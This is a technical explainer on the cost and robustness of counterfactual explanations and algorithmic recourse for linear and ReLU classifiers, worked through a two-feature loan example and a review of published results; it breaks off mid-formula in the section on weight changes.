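# The cost of robust counterfactual explanations in linear and neural models

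## What are a counterfactual explanation, its cost and its robustness?

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input that receives the desired decision from a machine-learning model when the original did not. The usual example is a refused loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, imagined a lender that turns down an applicant with an income of £30,000 and adds that £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant learns something that the decision depended on, even though the lender discloses nothing about the inner workings of its model, which may have millions of parameters and be a trade secret.

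Wachter and colleagues, writing about European data protection law, saw three uses for such statements: understanding a decision, contesting it, and learning what to change to get a better one. A counterfactual given to a person as advice is called *recourse*. Acting on advice takes time, so recourse must still work when the person returns to the lender.

Most classifiers compute a number, the *logit*, and convert it into a probability. The *class score* is the probability that the model assigns to the desired class, here "approve". It rises with the logit and equals 0.5 when the logit is 0. The inputs with logit 0 form the *decision boundary*, where the model switches from one class to the other. A counterfactual is *valid* for a model if that model puts it in the desired class, and its *margin* is how far its logit is above 0.

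Authors differ on whether the boundary itself counts as approval. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) accepts any class score of at least 0.5, so a point with logit 0 is valid. Others require a score above 0.5, in which case no nearest counterfactual exists, because valid points can lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. The calculations below count the boundary as approval.

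The *cost* of a counterfactual is the size of the change from the original input, usually measured as L1 or L2 distance. L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes in all the features, and L2 is straight-line distance. Distance is a rough proxy for the effort of making the change. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, mention alternatives such as shifts in percentile and costs learned from people's comparisons of features.

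Scaling matters as much as the choice of distance, so a cost figure means little unless both are given. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades, then looked for changes that would bring each student up to an average prediction. For a student with a college grade-point average of 2.7 and an entrance-exam score of 18.3, plain squared L2 distance produced a counterfactual with a grade-point average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops around 4. With L1 distance and each feature's change divided by that feature's typical spread in the data, the grade-point average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

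Now take a lender whose model uses two features, income x₁ and savings x₂, both in units of £10,000, and computes the logit

3x₁ + 4x₂ − 17.

An applicant at (1, 1) has a logit of −10, so the lender refuses the application. The logit rises fastest in the direction of the weights (3, 4), where each unit of L2 distance adds √(3² + 4²) = 5. Raising the logit to 0 therefore takes 2 units, and the shortest route ends at (1, 1) + 2 · (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 2.6), which means an income of £22,000 and savings of £26,000. The logit there is 6.6 + 10.4 − 17 = 0. This counterfactual is valid, with a cost of 2 and no margin.

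Under L1 cost, the lowest-cost advice is instead to change only the feature with the larger weight, raising savings to £35,000 and leaving income alone, for a cost of 2.5. The point (2.2, 2.6) has an L1 cost of 2.8.

### Two ways to pose the search

In the constrained formulation, the counterfactual x′ minimises cost(x, x′) subject to the model approving x′. Usually x′ may also differ from x only in ways a person can act on, which rules out a change of race, for instance. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) lists other desirable properties, such as altering few features and resembling real data. A solution to the constrained problem is optimal in that no valid counterfactual meeting the same restrictions costs less.

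Algorithms that work by gradient descent need something smoother. They minimise

loss(x′) + λ · cost(x, x′),

where the loss is small when the model's output at x′ is close to the desired one, and λ sets the exchange rate between the two terms. Wachter and colleagues attached λ to the loss, and raised it step by step until the solution came close enough to the target. Upadhyay and colleagues, like most later authors, attach it to the cost, so a larger λ gives a cheaper counterfactual.

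The two formulations can give different counterfactuals, even for the loan model. Suppose the loss is the negative logarithm of the class score, a standard choice, and the cost is L2 distance. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the search stops where the class score equals 1 − λ/5. With λ = 0.5, the class score is 0.9 and the cost is about 2.44, so the counterfactual has some margin even though none was required. With λ = 3, the class score is 0.4, the cost drops to 1.92 and the counterfactual is invalid.

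Experiments with trained models show the same trade-off. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) varied the weights on three datasets and found that a heavier weight on cost consistently shortened the change, typically at the expense of validity. An algorithm's counterfactual can therefore cost more or less than the best possible one for reasons unrelated to robustness.

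### How advice goes wrong

The lender may retrain its model before the applicant returns. Upadhyay and colleagues explain that firms usually do this to keep their models accurate as the population behind the data drifts. Corrections to old records also lead to refits. Suppose a refit changes only the weight on income, from 3 to 2.9. The point (2.2, 2.6) now has logit −0.22, and the lender refuses an applicant who did exactly as advised.

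*Robustness to model change* means that the counterfactual stays valid after the model is retrained, updated or replaced. A full definition must also specify which new models count. Upadhyay and colleagues assume *bounded parameter change*, meaning that no future model's weights differ from the current model's by more than a fixed amount in a chosen norm. They then replace the loss in the second formulation with the highest loss that any model within the bound could produce. Kostrzewa and Zięba define robustness as the probability that the counterfactual stays valid for a model drawn from a distribution of changed models. Their definition can include changes of architecture, where the old and new weights can't be compared one by one.

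Models can also disagree without any retraining. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, start from an old observation in statistics that one dataset often supports several classifiers with almost equal error rates. Because of this *model multiplicity*, one model may refuse a loan that an equally accurate one would grant. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), drawing on earlier measurements, reports that models disagree most near decision boundaries, where the lowest-cost counterfactuals lie.

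Suppose the lender had also fitted a model with logit 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 17. The applicant at (1, 1) is refused under this model too, with the same logit of −10, but at (2.2, 2.6) the logit is −0.4, which is still a refusal. A counterfactual that is robust to multiplicity must be accepted under both models, and the nearest such point is about (2.43, 2.43), at distance 2.02. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), notes that this problem closely resembles model change but does not assume that the data have shifted or that the models share an architecture.

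A counterfactual has *robustness to noisy execution* if it stays valid when the person carries it out only approximately. In *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues (2022) give the example of someone advised to raise their salary by $500 whose promotion brings $505 or $499.95. In the loan example, an applicant who saves £25,000 instead of £26,000 arrives at (2.2, 2.5), where the logit is −0.4.

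The 2022 paper models the slip as random noise and defines the *invalidation rate* as the probability that this noise makes a valid counterfactual invalid. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) considers the worst case and requires the same advice to work for every individual in a set around the recorded one. When the advice is a fixed amount to add to each feature, this is equivalent to requiring that it still work after any slip in a corresponding set.

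Counterfactual advice can be valid and still look arbitrary. Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, describe two applicants with similar finances who are both refused a loan. One needs a small increase in monthly income, while the other needs a large increase and several other changes. Artelt and colleagues treat this as a matter of individual fairness and measure it by how far the counterfactual moves, on average, when the input moves slightly. Both applicants might get their loans by following the advice, so the problem is inconsistency between explanations. The subject from here on is whether one piece of advice keeps working, and at what extra cost, under model change, model multiplicity and noisy execution.

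### Linear models, ReLU networks and local approximations

In a linear model, the logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Logistic regression is the standard example. The decision boundary is a straight line with two features and a flat surface with more, and a given step changes the logit by the same amount wherever it starts. The L2 distance to the boundary is the absolute value of the logit divided by the length of the weight vector. In the loan example, this distance is 10/5 = 2.

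Neural networks lack this uniformity. Many consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units is linear in patches. Its slope stays fixed as long as the same units are active and changes where a unit switches on or off.

A network with three neurons shows how this affects recourse. The neurons compute max{0, x₁}, max{0, x₂} and max{0, x₁ + x₂ − 4}, and the logit is 3 times the first output plus 4 times the second minus 2 times the third, minus 17. At (1, 1) the third neuron is off, so the network has the same logit and slope as the linear model. At (2.2, 2.6) it is on and subtracts 1.6, which leaves a logit of −1.6 and a refusal. The nearest valid point is (2.2, 3.4), at distance 2.68. This cannot be inferred from the model's behaviour near (1,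 1).

Exact methods can find such points by representing each neuron's on-or-off state as a binary variable in an optimisation problem, but this is infeasible for large networks. Gradient descent scales better, but Vidal and Ferry warn that it can settle on poor solutions and change the input much more than necessary.

Some methods avoid the difficulty by replacing the network with a linear model. The best-known tool for this is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* to explain any classifier's individual predictions. It draws samples around the input, records the classifier's output on each, and fits a linear model that gives nearby samples more weight. Upadhyay and colleagues use such a local approximation to extend their robust method from linear to non-linear models.

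Ribeiro and colleagues meant the linear fit to be faithful only near the input, and cautioned that there may be no faithful fit if the classifier is highly non-linear even there. Recourse adds another difficulty, because the counterfactual may lie well outside the region where the fit is good. For the three-neuron network, a fit to samples close enough to (1, 1) would reproduce 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 17 exactly and lead to the recommendation (2.2, 2.6), which the network rejects. *Robust Bayesian Recourse* (2022) notes more generally that recourse that is robust for the linear approximation may not be robust for the original model.

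The quality of the approximation also varies widely between datasets. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) measured LIME's average fidelity to neural networks at 0.93 on synthetic data, 0.54 on small-business loans and 0.02 on German credit records.

### The supposed trade-off

In the linear loan model, moving past the boundary leaves room for error. Moving one more unit in the direction of the weights leads to (2.8, 3.4), where the logit is 5 and the class score is 0.993, and raises the cost from 2 to 3. That counterfactual would remain valid under the refit, the rival model and the £1,000 shortfall in savings described above.

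Jiang and colleagues report that several works generalise from this pattern and discuss higher cost as a necessary condition for greater robustness. The reasoning is that a higher-cost counterfactual typically lies further from the decision boundary, which often raises its class score, and a higher class score is sufficient for some forms of robustness in linear models. This explains how extra cost can increase robustness, but it does not establish that greater robustness requires extra cost. They also describe the understanding of the trade-off in neural networks as limited, and cite experiments in which several robust methods often found lower-cost counterfactuals than methods that ignored robustness.

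## Why does the cheapest counterfactual break so easily?

If "robust" includes being valid under today's model, every robust counterfactual is also a valid one, so the cheapest robust counterfactual costs at least as much as the cheapest valid one. This holds for every kind of model and every cost function. Without that condition, the robust counterfactual can cost less. If the lender in the loan example were certain to raise the weight on income from 3 to 3.1, advice aimed only at the new model would cost 1.96, slightly less than the 2 that today's model requires.

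The cheapest robust counterfactual costs the same as the cheapest valid one if any of the cheapest valid counterfactuals is already robust, and strictly more otherwise. With continuous features it usually costs more, because minimising cost leaves no margin for error.

### A proof that the minimum is fragile

Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf turned this intuition into a theorem in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*. Their advice tells a person how much to add to each feature. Under three conditions, the cheapest valid advice fails for someone arbitrarily close to the person who received it:

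1. The cost is a strictly convex function of the change and is lowest when nothing changes.
2. If a person can make a change, they can also make any fraction of it.
3. Any causal links between features follow an additive noise model, in which each feature is a function of its causes plus a separate random term. This holds automatically if the features do not affect one another.

There is no condition on the classifier, so the theorem covers linear models, neural networks and decision trees alike.

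The proof works by contradiction, as the loan example shows. The cheapest advice for the applicant at (1, 1) is to add 1.2 to income and 1.6 to savings. Suppose this advice also worked for a neighbour with £100 less in savings, at (1, 0.99). The neighbour would end up at (2.2, 2.59), so the lender must approve that point. But the original applicant could reach the same point by adding 1.59 to savings instead of 1.6. That would be cheaper, so the original advice was not the cheapest. The same contradiction arises if the neighbour has only one pound or one penny less in savings.

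Read literally, the first condition excludes the L1 and L2 distances that most authors use. Neither is strictly convex, because doubling a change doubles its length, yet the paper lists such norms among the cost functions that qualify. The proof still holds for them because it requires only that a smaller change has a lower cost.

The cheapest counterfactual can also fail when the model changes slightly. Suppose the logit varies continuously, a smaller change costs less, and people can make any fraction of a change. The cheapest counterfactual then has a logit of exactly 0, because if the logit were positive, the person could have made a slightly smaller change. Any update that lowers the logit at that point, even slightly, makes the counterfactual invalid. In the loan example, moving the constant from −17 to −17.01 is enough. If the lender might make such an update, robust advice must cost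 strictly more than the cheapest valid advice. If updates are as likely to lower the logit at that point as to raise it, half of them break the advice, however small they are.

### How small a slip is enough

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured this fragility on five datasets: two about reoffending, one of demographic records, one of German credit records and one partly synthetic set modelled on loan approval. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks and generated minimum-cost recourse for the people these models rejected. They then used the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard algorithm for finding the smallest input change that flips a classifier's decision, to search for the smallest change to a person's starting features that would make the recourse fail.

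Alterations between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻² were enough, on a scale where 1 is one standard deviation of a feature. The standard deviation of age in the demographic data is 13.6 years, so an alteration in age alone would range from about seven minutes to about seven weeks.

Recourse was most brittle for linear models, because better optimisation makes ordinary recourse more fragile. Minimising cost is a convex problem for these models, so an algorithm can find the exact minimum, which the theorem proves is fragile. With a neural network, the search tends to stop short of the exact minimum, which may leave some accidental margin.

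The attack finds the worst error of a given size, and most real errors do less damage. Even so, random error that is symmetric around zero pushes the logit of an exact minimiser in a linear model below 0 half the time, whatever the size of the error.

### Where robustness can come free

All of this applies to exact minimisers. Practical algorithms often miss the minimum, so a robust method can return a cheaper counterfactual than a non-robust method if it searches better. The cheaper robust counterfactuals found in some experiments therefore don't contradict the subset argument.

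Discrete features violate the second condition, because a person either has a diploma or doesn't. Upadhyay and colleagues consider the simplest case, a model that approves people when a yes-or-no feature, coded 0 or 1, exceeds a threshold between 0 and 1. The only possible advice is to go from 0 to 1. If the lender moves the threshold but keeps it below 1, that advice still works. If the threshold reaches 1, the model approves nobody. A larger change would not have helped in either case. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did not test this situation in their attack experiment, because they treated the categorical features that people could change as if they were continuous.

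In a decision tree, the cheapest counterfactual can be robust to one kind of change and fragile to another, because the tree's output changes in jumps. If a tree gives a logit of 2 for incomes of at least £30,000 and −2 for anything lower, the cheapest counterfactual is an income of exactly £30,000, which has a margin of 2 without any further increase in income. It survives any refit that keeps the cut-off and lowers the upper value by less than 2, but it fails if the cut-off rises to £30,500 or the applicant falls a pound short. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (Dutta, Long and colleagues, 2022) makes the related point that a high class score is weak protection in models that add up many trees, because a high-scoring point can be right next to a region of refusals.

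A counterfactual can start deep in the approved region if the method recommends the profile of a real person whom the model approved, since few real people sit exactly on the boundary. Dutta and colleagues trained a tree ensemble on German credit data, removed a single record, and retrained with the same settings. About 73% of the counterfactuals from two methods that look for the closest approved point stayed valid, compared with 92.5% when the counterfactual was the nearest approved person in the dataset. Making the nearest-person counterfactuals robust may add little or no distance, but only because they are already farther from the applicant than the closest approved point.

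### When no robust counterfactual exists

Sometimes no robust counterfactual exists. Suppose the loan applicant can't change her income of £10,000 and can't save more than £35,000. The highest logit she can reach is 3 + 14 − 17 = 0, at (1, 3.5). That point is a valid counterfactual, but it has no margin, so no robust counterfactual is available to her.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show that this can happen to everyone at once, even if people can change every feature freely. Their counterexample is a classifier that approves and refuses in alternating stripes. If the stripes are narrower than the slips that the advice must withstand, everybody has a valid counterfactual a short step away, and nobody has a robust one. (The sine function printed in the paper produces stripes that get wider as its parameter shrinks, so for small slips the example needs that parameter inverted. The idea is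 sound.)

They also give two sets of conditions that guarantee robust advice. In both, the causal relations between features must be linear, which includes the case where features do not affect one another:

- People can change every feature, and there is at least one profile whose whole neighbourhood the classifier approves. Everyone can then move to that profile.
- The classifier is linear, and there is at least one feature that people can raise or lower without limit and that affects the logit. Savings would qualify in the loan example, because each additional £10,000 adds 4 to the logit.

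Few real features are unlimited, so the second guarantee is weaker in practice than it sounds. Both guarantees also cover slips by the person, not changes to the model. When the model can change, whether robust advice exists depends on which future models are considered. If the permitted change is large enough to set both weights in the loan model to zero, one possible future model has a logit of −17 for every applicant, and no advice is robust to it.

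### How often refits break advice

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often ordinary updates invalidate counterfactuals. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) made an early attempt to answer that question in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*. They split the cost of a counterfactual into the distance to the decision boundary and the distance beyond it, and assumed that the first part has the same average for any two counterfactuals. Under that assumption, the costlier counterfactual lies further beyond the boundary on average, so it is less likely to fail.

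Higher-cost counterfactuals are more robust on average, but this may not hold for a given pair. In the loan example, raising income alone to about £43,300 costs 3.33 and leaves no margin, while the point (2.8, 3.4) costs 3 and has a logit of 5. Extra distance adds robustness only if it is in a direction that increases the margin.

Rawal and colleagues also derived a formula for a linear model whose boundary moves parallel to itself, by a distance δ, into the region it used to approve. They assumed that the search has a constant chance of stopping at each step beyond the boundary. The overshoot then follows an exponential distribution with average 1/ρ, and the probability that the move invalidates a counterfactual is

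1 − e^(−ρδ).

If the boundary moves by as much as the average overshoot, 63% of the counterfactuals fail. The probability of failure falls to zero as the shift δ does. If the search becomes more precise and the overshoot shrinks towards zero, the probability approaches 1 for any positive δ, in agreement with the fragility theorem.

Upadhyay and colleagues aimed for a more general result, a lower bound on the probability that a refit invalidates recourse generated without regard to model change. They took a linear model and assumed that the recourse points follow the same Gaussian distribution as the population. Let r be the average logit in the population divided by its standard deviation, both under the old model. In the preprint, the theorem puts the probability of invalidation at no less than

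½ · √(2e/π) · (√(β − 1)/β) · e^(−βr²/2),

where β can be any number from 1 upwards. When the new model's average logit is positive, the condition on the refit amounts to requiring that the same ratio is no higher under the new model than under the old one.

The bound can't be right, because it doesn't depend on the size of the refit. A refit that changes nothing meets the condition and invalidates nothing, yet for r = 1 and the best choice of β, the formula gives an invalidation probability of at least 0.148. The bound also fails for very small refits. When recourse points are spread out as the theorem assumes, a slight movement of the boundary affects only the few points close to it, so the true probability must approach zero as the change shrinks.

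The error is a dropped term in the proof in Upadhyay and colleagues' appendix. The proof starts from the share of points that the old model approves minus the share that the new model approves. At least that share of points must have lost their approval. The next step discards the second share. Removing a subtracted term makes the result larger, so the proof ends with a lower bound on the share of points that the *old* model approves, and the new model no longer appears in the calculation.

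The reasoning still supports the stated bound when the approved share falls by at least as much as the bound. With r = 1, the old model approves 84% of the population, and the new one would have to approve no more than about 69%. That is a big change, whereas the paper aims to protect people from updates it describes as "small (and not drastic)". Other refits may also invalidate that many points, for instance by tilting the boundary so that some people gain approval and others lose it, but the proof does not establish this.

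The Gaussian assumption also fits the cheapest counterfactuals poorly because they collect at the boundary, where even a tiny change from refitting the model can invalidate many of them. The theorem's conclusion that ordinary recourse is at serious risk is still reasonable, but the fragility argument and experiments, rather than the Gaussian assumption, support it.

Failure rates in those experiments vary widely. Rawal and colleagues generated counterfactuals for models trained on bail records from 1978 and tested them on models trained on records from 1980. Under logistic regression, 98% of the counterfactuals found with the method of Wachter and colleagues failed, although the two models had similar accuracy (94% and 95.4%). Under the larger of two neural networks, 0.13% failed. On German credit data, where the update was a correction of the records, the failure rate for logistic regression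 was 3.9%. High accuracy before and after an update is evidently a poor guide to whether old advice still works.

Whether a counterfactual stays valid also depends on how the model changes. Kostrzewa and Zięba tested a fixed set of counterfactuals against eight kinds of changed neural network. On a breast cancer dataset, 96% of the counterfactuals from Wachter and colleagues' method remained valid after small random changes to the network's parameters, but only 50% did after retraining on the same data from a new random starting point. Averaged over the study's four datasets, the small parameter changes altered 0.95% of predictions on test data and the new starting points altered 4.57%. Retraining can thus invalidate half of the counterfactuals while changing less than 5% of predictions, because counterfactuals move people to the area where the models disagree.

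The 96% also implies that the method does not return exact minimisers, since a point exactly on the boundary would fail about half the time under random parameter changes of any size. This is probably because a search with a loss term tends to leave a margin.

### Should advice survive a new model?

One can object that advice ought to change when the model does. If a recession makes a certain level of savings a poorer sign that someone will repay, a lender that sticks to last year's advice will make loans that end in default, which hurts the borrowers as well.

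Dutta and colleagues accept the objection for what they call drastic changes, such as those that follow a major shift in the data. In those cases, they write, one may prefer the old and new models to give different counterfactuals. They also prove that robustness to arbitrary change is impossible for tree ensembles, since for any such model there is another that invalidates all of the first model's counterfactuals within a given dataset. They aim for robustness to small changes, meaning retraining on data from the same distribution or minor adjustments to the training settings.

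The case for robustness is strongest for small changes to the model. When a lender retrains after dropping one record or with a new random seed, it has learned nothing relevant about the applicant, so refusing her after she has followed the advice is close to arbitrary. Recent work also focuses on small changes. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), for instance, requires counterfactuals to remain valid only under sufficiently small changes to the model.

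The distinction gives no rule for the cases in between. The two bail models came from data two years apart, and nearly all the logistic regression advice failed. Whether that was a drastic change that should have overridden the advice or routine drift that it should have withstood depends on why the boundary moved, which the failure rate alone doesn't show. Counting more changes as routine drift broadens the set of future models that a counterfactual must withstand. This leaves fewer robust counterfactuals, so the cost of the cheapest one can rise but not fall.

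A lender could avoid asking applicants for larger changes by recording its past advice and approving anyone who follows it, whatever the new model outputs. Dutta and colleagues object that the records take up a lot of storage, and that two nearly identical applicants could get opposite decisions because only one had received advice earlier. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues add that approving someone whom the model now expects to default may lead to losses for the bank and bankruptcy for the borrower, while breaking the promise wastes the person's effort and damages trust. They prefer to make the advice robust beforehand, but acknowledge that unless the lender also changes its model, the whole burden falls on the applicant, who has to do more to get the same loan.

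## How much does robustness cost in a linear model?

For a linear model, the minimum cost of a robust counterfactual can be calculated exactly once we specify what the advice must withstand. In the loan example, the minimum cost of a valid counterfactual is 2. This rises to 2.5 if the advice must withstand any slip of up to £5,000 by the applicant. It is 3.16 if the advice may fail only 1% of the time when each feature misses its target by a random amount with a standard deviation of £5,000. If the applicant acts precisely but the lender may shift its weights by up to 0.5, the cost is about 2.38. We can't use these figures to rank the three dangers, because half a unit of income (£5,000) and half a unit of weight are different quantities.

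### A slip of limited size

Suppose the applicant may miss her target by up to 0.5 in L2 distance, in any direction. She might fall £5,000 short on savings, for instance, or £3,000 short on income and £4,000 short on savings. A slip (s₁, s₂) changes the logit by 3s₁ + 4s₂, wherever she started. The slip that lowers the logit most has length 0.5 and points opposite to the weights. This slip is (−0.3, −0.4), and it lowers the logit by 0.9 + 1.6 = 2.5.

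A counterfactual therefore remains valid after every permitted slip if and only if its logit is at least 2.5. The applicant's logit has to rise from −10 to 2.5 at a rate of 5 per unit of distance, so the applicant has to move 2.5 units, to (2.5, 3.0). The worst slip from there ends at (2.2, 2.6), exactly on the decision boundary.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues prove the general version. Advice withstands every slip of size up to ε if and only if it is valid for a second linear model, which has the same weights and an acceptance threshold raised by

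ε · ‖w‖*.

Here w stands for the weights and ‖w‖* for their *dual norm*, the most that a slip of size 1 can change the logit. The dual norm depends on how one measures slips:

| How slips are measured | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Rise in threshold for ε = 0.5 | L2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Total over all features (L1) | largest weight, 4 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Each feature separately (L∞) | sum of weights, 7 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

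Finding the smallest change that is robust for the original model is therefore the same as finding the smallest change that works for the stricter one. Any existing method for linear models can do this, including methods that also require realistic profiles or fairness between groups.

The same reasoning gives a formula for the price. The logit can rise by at most a certain amount per unit of cost, and that amount is again a dual norm of the weights, this time for the distance that measures cost. If people can change every feature freely, the cheapest robust advice costs

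(shortfall + ε · ‖w‖*slip) / ‖w‖*cost,

where the shortfall is how far the original logit lies below 0. When slips and cost use the same distance, the dual norms cancel and the extra cost is exactly ε. It does not depend on the weights or on how far the applicant is from approval.

The extra cost can be much larger than ε when cost and shortfall are measured by different distances. For example, if a model has 20 equal weights, cost is the L1 distance, and each feature can fall short by up to £1,000, the worst case is a £1,000 shortfall in all 20 features. Making up for it adds £20,000 to the cost.

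Part of this result holds for any model, provided that cost and slips use the same distance and people can make any fraction of a change. Advice that withstands slips of up to 0.5 then costs at least 0.5 more than the cheapest counterfactual. Stopping 0.5 short of the target is one such slip, so the model must also approve the person at that point. That point is therefore a valid counterfactual and costs at least as much as the cheapest one, and reaching the target costs 0.5 more. In a linear model, the cheapest robust advice costs exactly 0.5 more because the boundary is flat, so a step straight away from it gains the same distance from every part of it.

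### Features that cannot change, and features that affect each other

If the applicant can raise only her savings, the threshold still rises by 2.5, because her income might slip as well. Each unit of savings adds only 4 to the logit, so withstanding a slip of 0.5 raises the cost by 0.625, from 2.5 to 3.125. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also bound the extra cost as a share of the original cost, and their bound grows with the weights on features that people cannot change.

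Causal links can raise the cost further. In an example from the same paper, savings equal income plus an independent amount, so each extra unit of income brings an extra unit of savings. If the lender advises our applicant to raise only her income, each extra unit adds 3 + 4 = 7 to the logit, and the smallest valid rise is 10/7, or about 1.43.

An unexpected fall in income now also lowers savings, so it reduces the score by 7 per unit, while an independent fall in savings reduces it by 4. The dual norm is therefore √(7² + 4²) ≈ 8.06 instead of 5, the threshold rises by 4.03, and the robust advice is to raise income by 2.00. Robustness costs 0.58 here, compared with 0.5 when the features are independent and she can change both.

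### Testing the raised threshold

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues generated robust recourse for logistic regressions on their five datasets, with ε ranging from 0.001 to 0.5 standard deviations, and then ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on it. Every change that invalidated the recourse was larger than ε, but only slightly. They conclude that the recourse is robust and costs no more than necessary.

The first half of that conclusion is direct evidence for the theorem. The second half needs another step, because advice can land exactly on the raised threshold and still cost more than necessary. For example, raising only our applicant's income, to £51,700, gives a logit of about 2.5 at a cost of 4.17, and a slip of just over 0.5 would break that advice too. For a linear model, however, the search finds the exact minimum cost, so it does not return such advice.

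*Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) uses the same dual-norm formula for linear models and suggests presenting the result to the person as a range. If income and savings can each slip independently by up to £5,000, the closest robust target for our applicant is (2.62, 3.16). The lender can tell her that any combination of income between £21,200 and £31,200 and savings between £26,600 and £36,600 will do. The worst combination, £21,200 and £26,600, has a logit of exactly 0. The upper limits are unnecessary in this model because more income or savings never lowers the logit.

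### Random error

A worst-case guarantee ignores how likely each error is. In *Probabilistically Robust Recourse*, Pawelczyk and colleagues instead assume that each feature misses its target by an independent Gaussian amount with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. They then study the cost of keeping the invalidation rate at a chosen level r.

Let σ be 0.5, or £5,000 per feature. The logit shift has standard deviation 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 from the slip in income and 4 × 0.5 = 2 from the slip in savings. The slips are independent, so the total shift is Gaussian with standard deviation √(1.5² + 2²) = 2.5. In general, this standard deviation is σ times the L2 length of the weights, ‖w‖₂.

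The advice fails when this shift is more negative than the margin is large. If the counterfactual's logit is s, the invalidation rate is

1 − Φ(s / (σ‖w‖₂)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. Turning the formula round gives the logit needed for a rate r:

s = σ‖w‖₂ · Φ⁻¹(1 − r).

This again raises the threshold. For a rate of 10%, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, so the logit must reach 2.5 × 1.28 = 3.20. The applicant's logit has to rise by 13.20, and each unit of cost raises it by 5, so the cost is 2.64. The other rows of the table are calculated the same way.

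| Invalidation rate | Logit needed | Class score | L2 cost | Marginal cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.013 |
| 10% | 3.20 | 0.961 | 2.64 | 0.028 |
| 1% | 5.82 | 0.997 | 3.16 | 0.19 |
| 0.1% | 7.73 | 0.9996 | 3.55 | 1.5 |

The last column is the slope of the cost at that rate, meaning the extra cost per unit of further reduction in the rate. Pawelczyk and colleagues derive it as σ/φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − r)) for a person who moves straight along the weights, where φ is the height of the Gaussian bell curve. Near a rate of 50%, φ is large and many possible slips lie close to the point of failure, so a little extra margin prevents many failures. As the rate approaches zero, the same extra margin prevents fewer failures, φ approaches 0, and the marginal cost grows without limit. No finite cost brings the rate to zero, because a Gaussian slip can be arbitrarily large.

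The total cost grows far more slowly than the last column might suggest. Cutting the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% adds 0.38 to the cost, and cutting it from 0.1% to 0.01% adds 0.31. At a failure rate of one in a million, the cost is 4.38, a little over twice the cost at a 50% failure rate. As the failure rate falls, the added cost per percentage point rises, but the added cost per tenfold reduction falls slightly.

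### What the angle means

The formula that Pawelczyk and colleagues give for the cost of reaching a rate r has one more term:

cost = (σ/ω) · (Φ⁻¹(1 − r) − c).

The constant c is the original logit divided by σ‖w‖₂, which is −10/2.5 = −4 for our applicant. The term ω is the cosine of the angle between the change and the weight vector. If the applicant moves straight along the weight vector, ω is 1 and the formula gives 0.5 × (Φ⁻¹(1 − r) + 4), which matches the costs in the table.

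A change in any other direction has a higher cost for the same invalidation rate, because part of the change does not affect the model's score. If the applicant changes only her savings, ω is 4/5, and the cost of reaching a 1% invalidation rate is 3.95. If she changes only her income, ω is 3/5, and the cost of reaching the same rate is 5.27.

The formula gives the cost of achieving a given rate in a given direction, and this cost is lowest only when ω = 1. The theorem that cost increases with robustness also holds ω fixed, so a method that corrects a bad direction can improve both. The trade-off remains for the lowest-cost advice, because the best direction is the same for every rate and the cost therefore rises strictly as the rate falls.

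### Turning a probability into a worst case

Someone who prefers a fixed ε can choose one large enough to cover most random slips. Maragno and colleagues do this by setting ε to the radius of a ball that contains the slip with a given probability. For Gaussian slips in k features, the radius is σ times the square root of the chi-square quantile at that probability, with k degrees of freedom. They note that this is conservative because large parts of the ball may be far from the decision boundary.

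The loan example shows how conservative this method can be. With two features, the ball that contains 99% of the slips has a radius of 1.52, so the advice is to make a change of size 3.52 when 3.16 would be enough. The true invalidation rate at 3.52 is about 0.12%, well below the 1% the applicant asked for.

The gap widens with the number of features. With 20 features and the same length of weights and shortfall, the 99% ball has a radius of 3.06 and the cost is 5.06, although the exact cost of a 1% failure rate is still 3.16. Slips in 20 dimensions are long, but nearly all of that length runs parallel to the boundary and so cannot cause a failure. Advice at a cost of 5.06 would fail less than once in a billion attempts.

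The guarantee can also make a target seem less robust to random slips than it is. The target (2.5, 3.0) withstands every slip of up to 0.5. If σ is 0.5, only 16% of random slips push the logit below 0, even though about 61% are longer than 0.5.

### A change in the weights

Suppose the applicant follows the advice exactly, but the lender refits its model. The weights (3, 4) can change by any vector (d₁, d₂) with an L2 length of at most 0.5, while the constant stays at −17. This is the simplest form of bounded parameter change.

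The refit changes the logit at a counterfactual x′ by d₁x₁′ + d₂x₂′. The roles have switched: the harm from a slip depends on the weights, whereas the harm from a refit depends on the profile that the refitted weights multiply. The worst change in weights points directly against the profile, so if the largest permitted change is α, the worst-case logit is

logit(x′) − α · ‖x′‖*,

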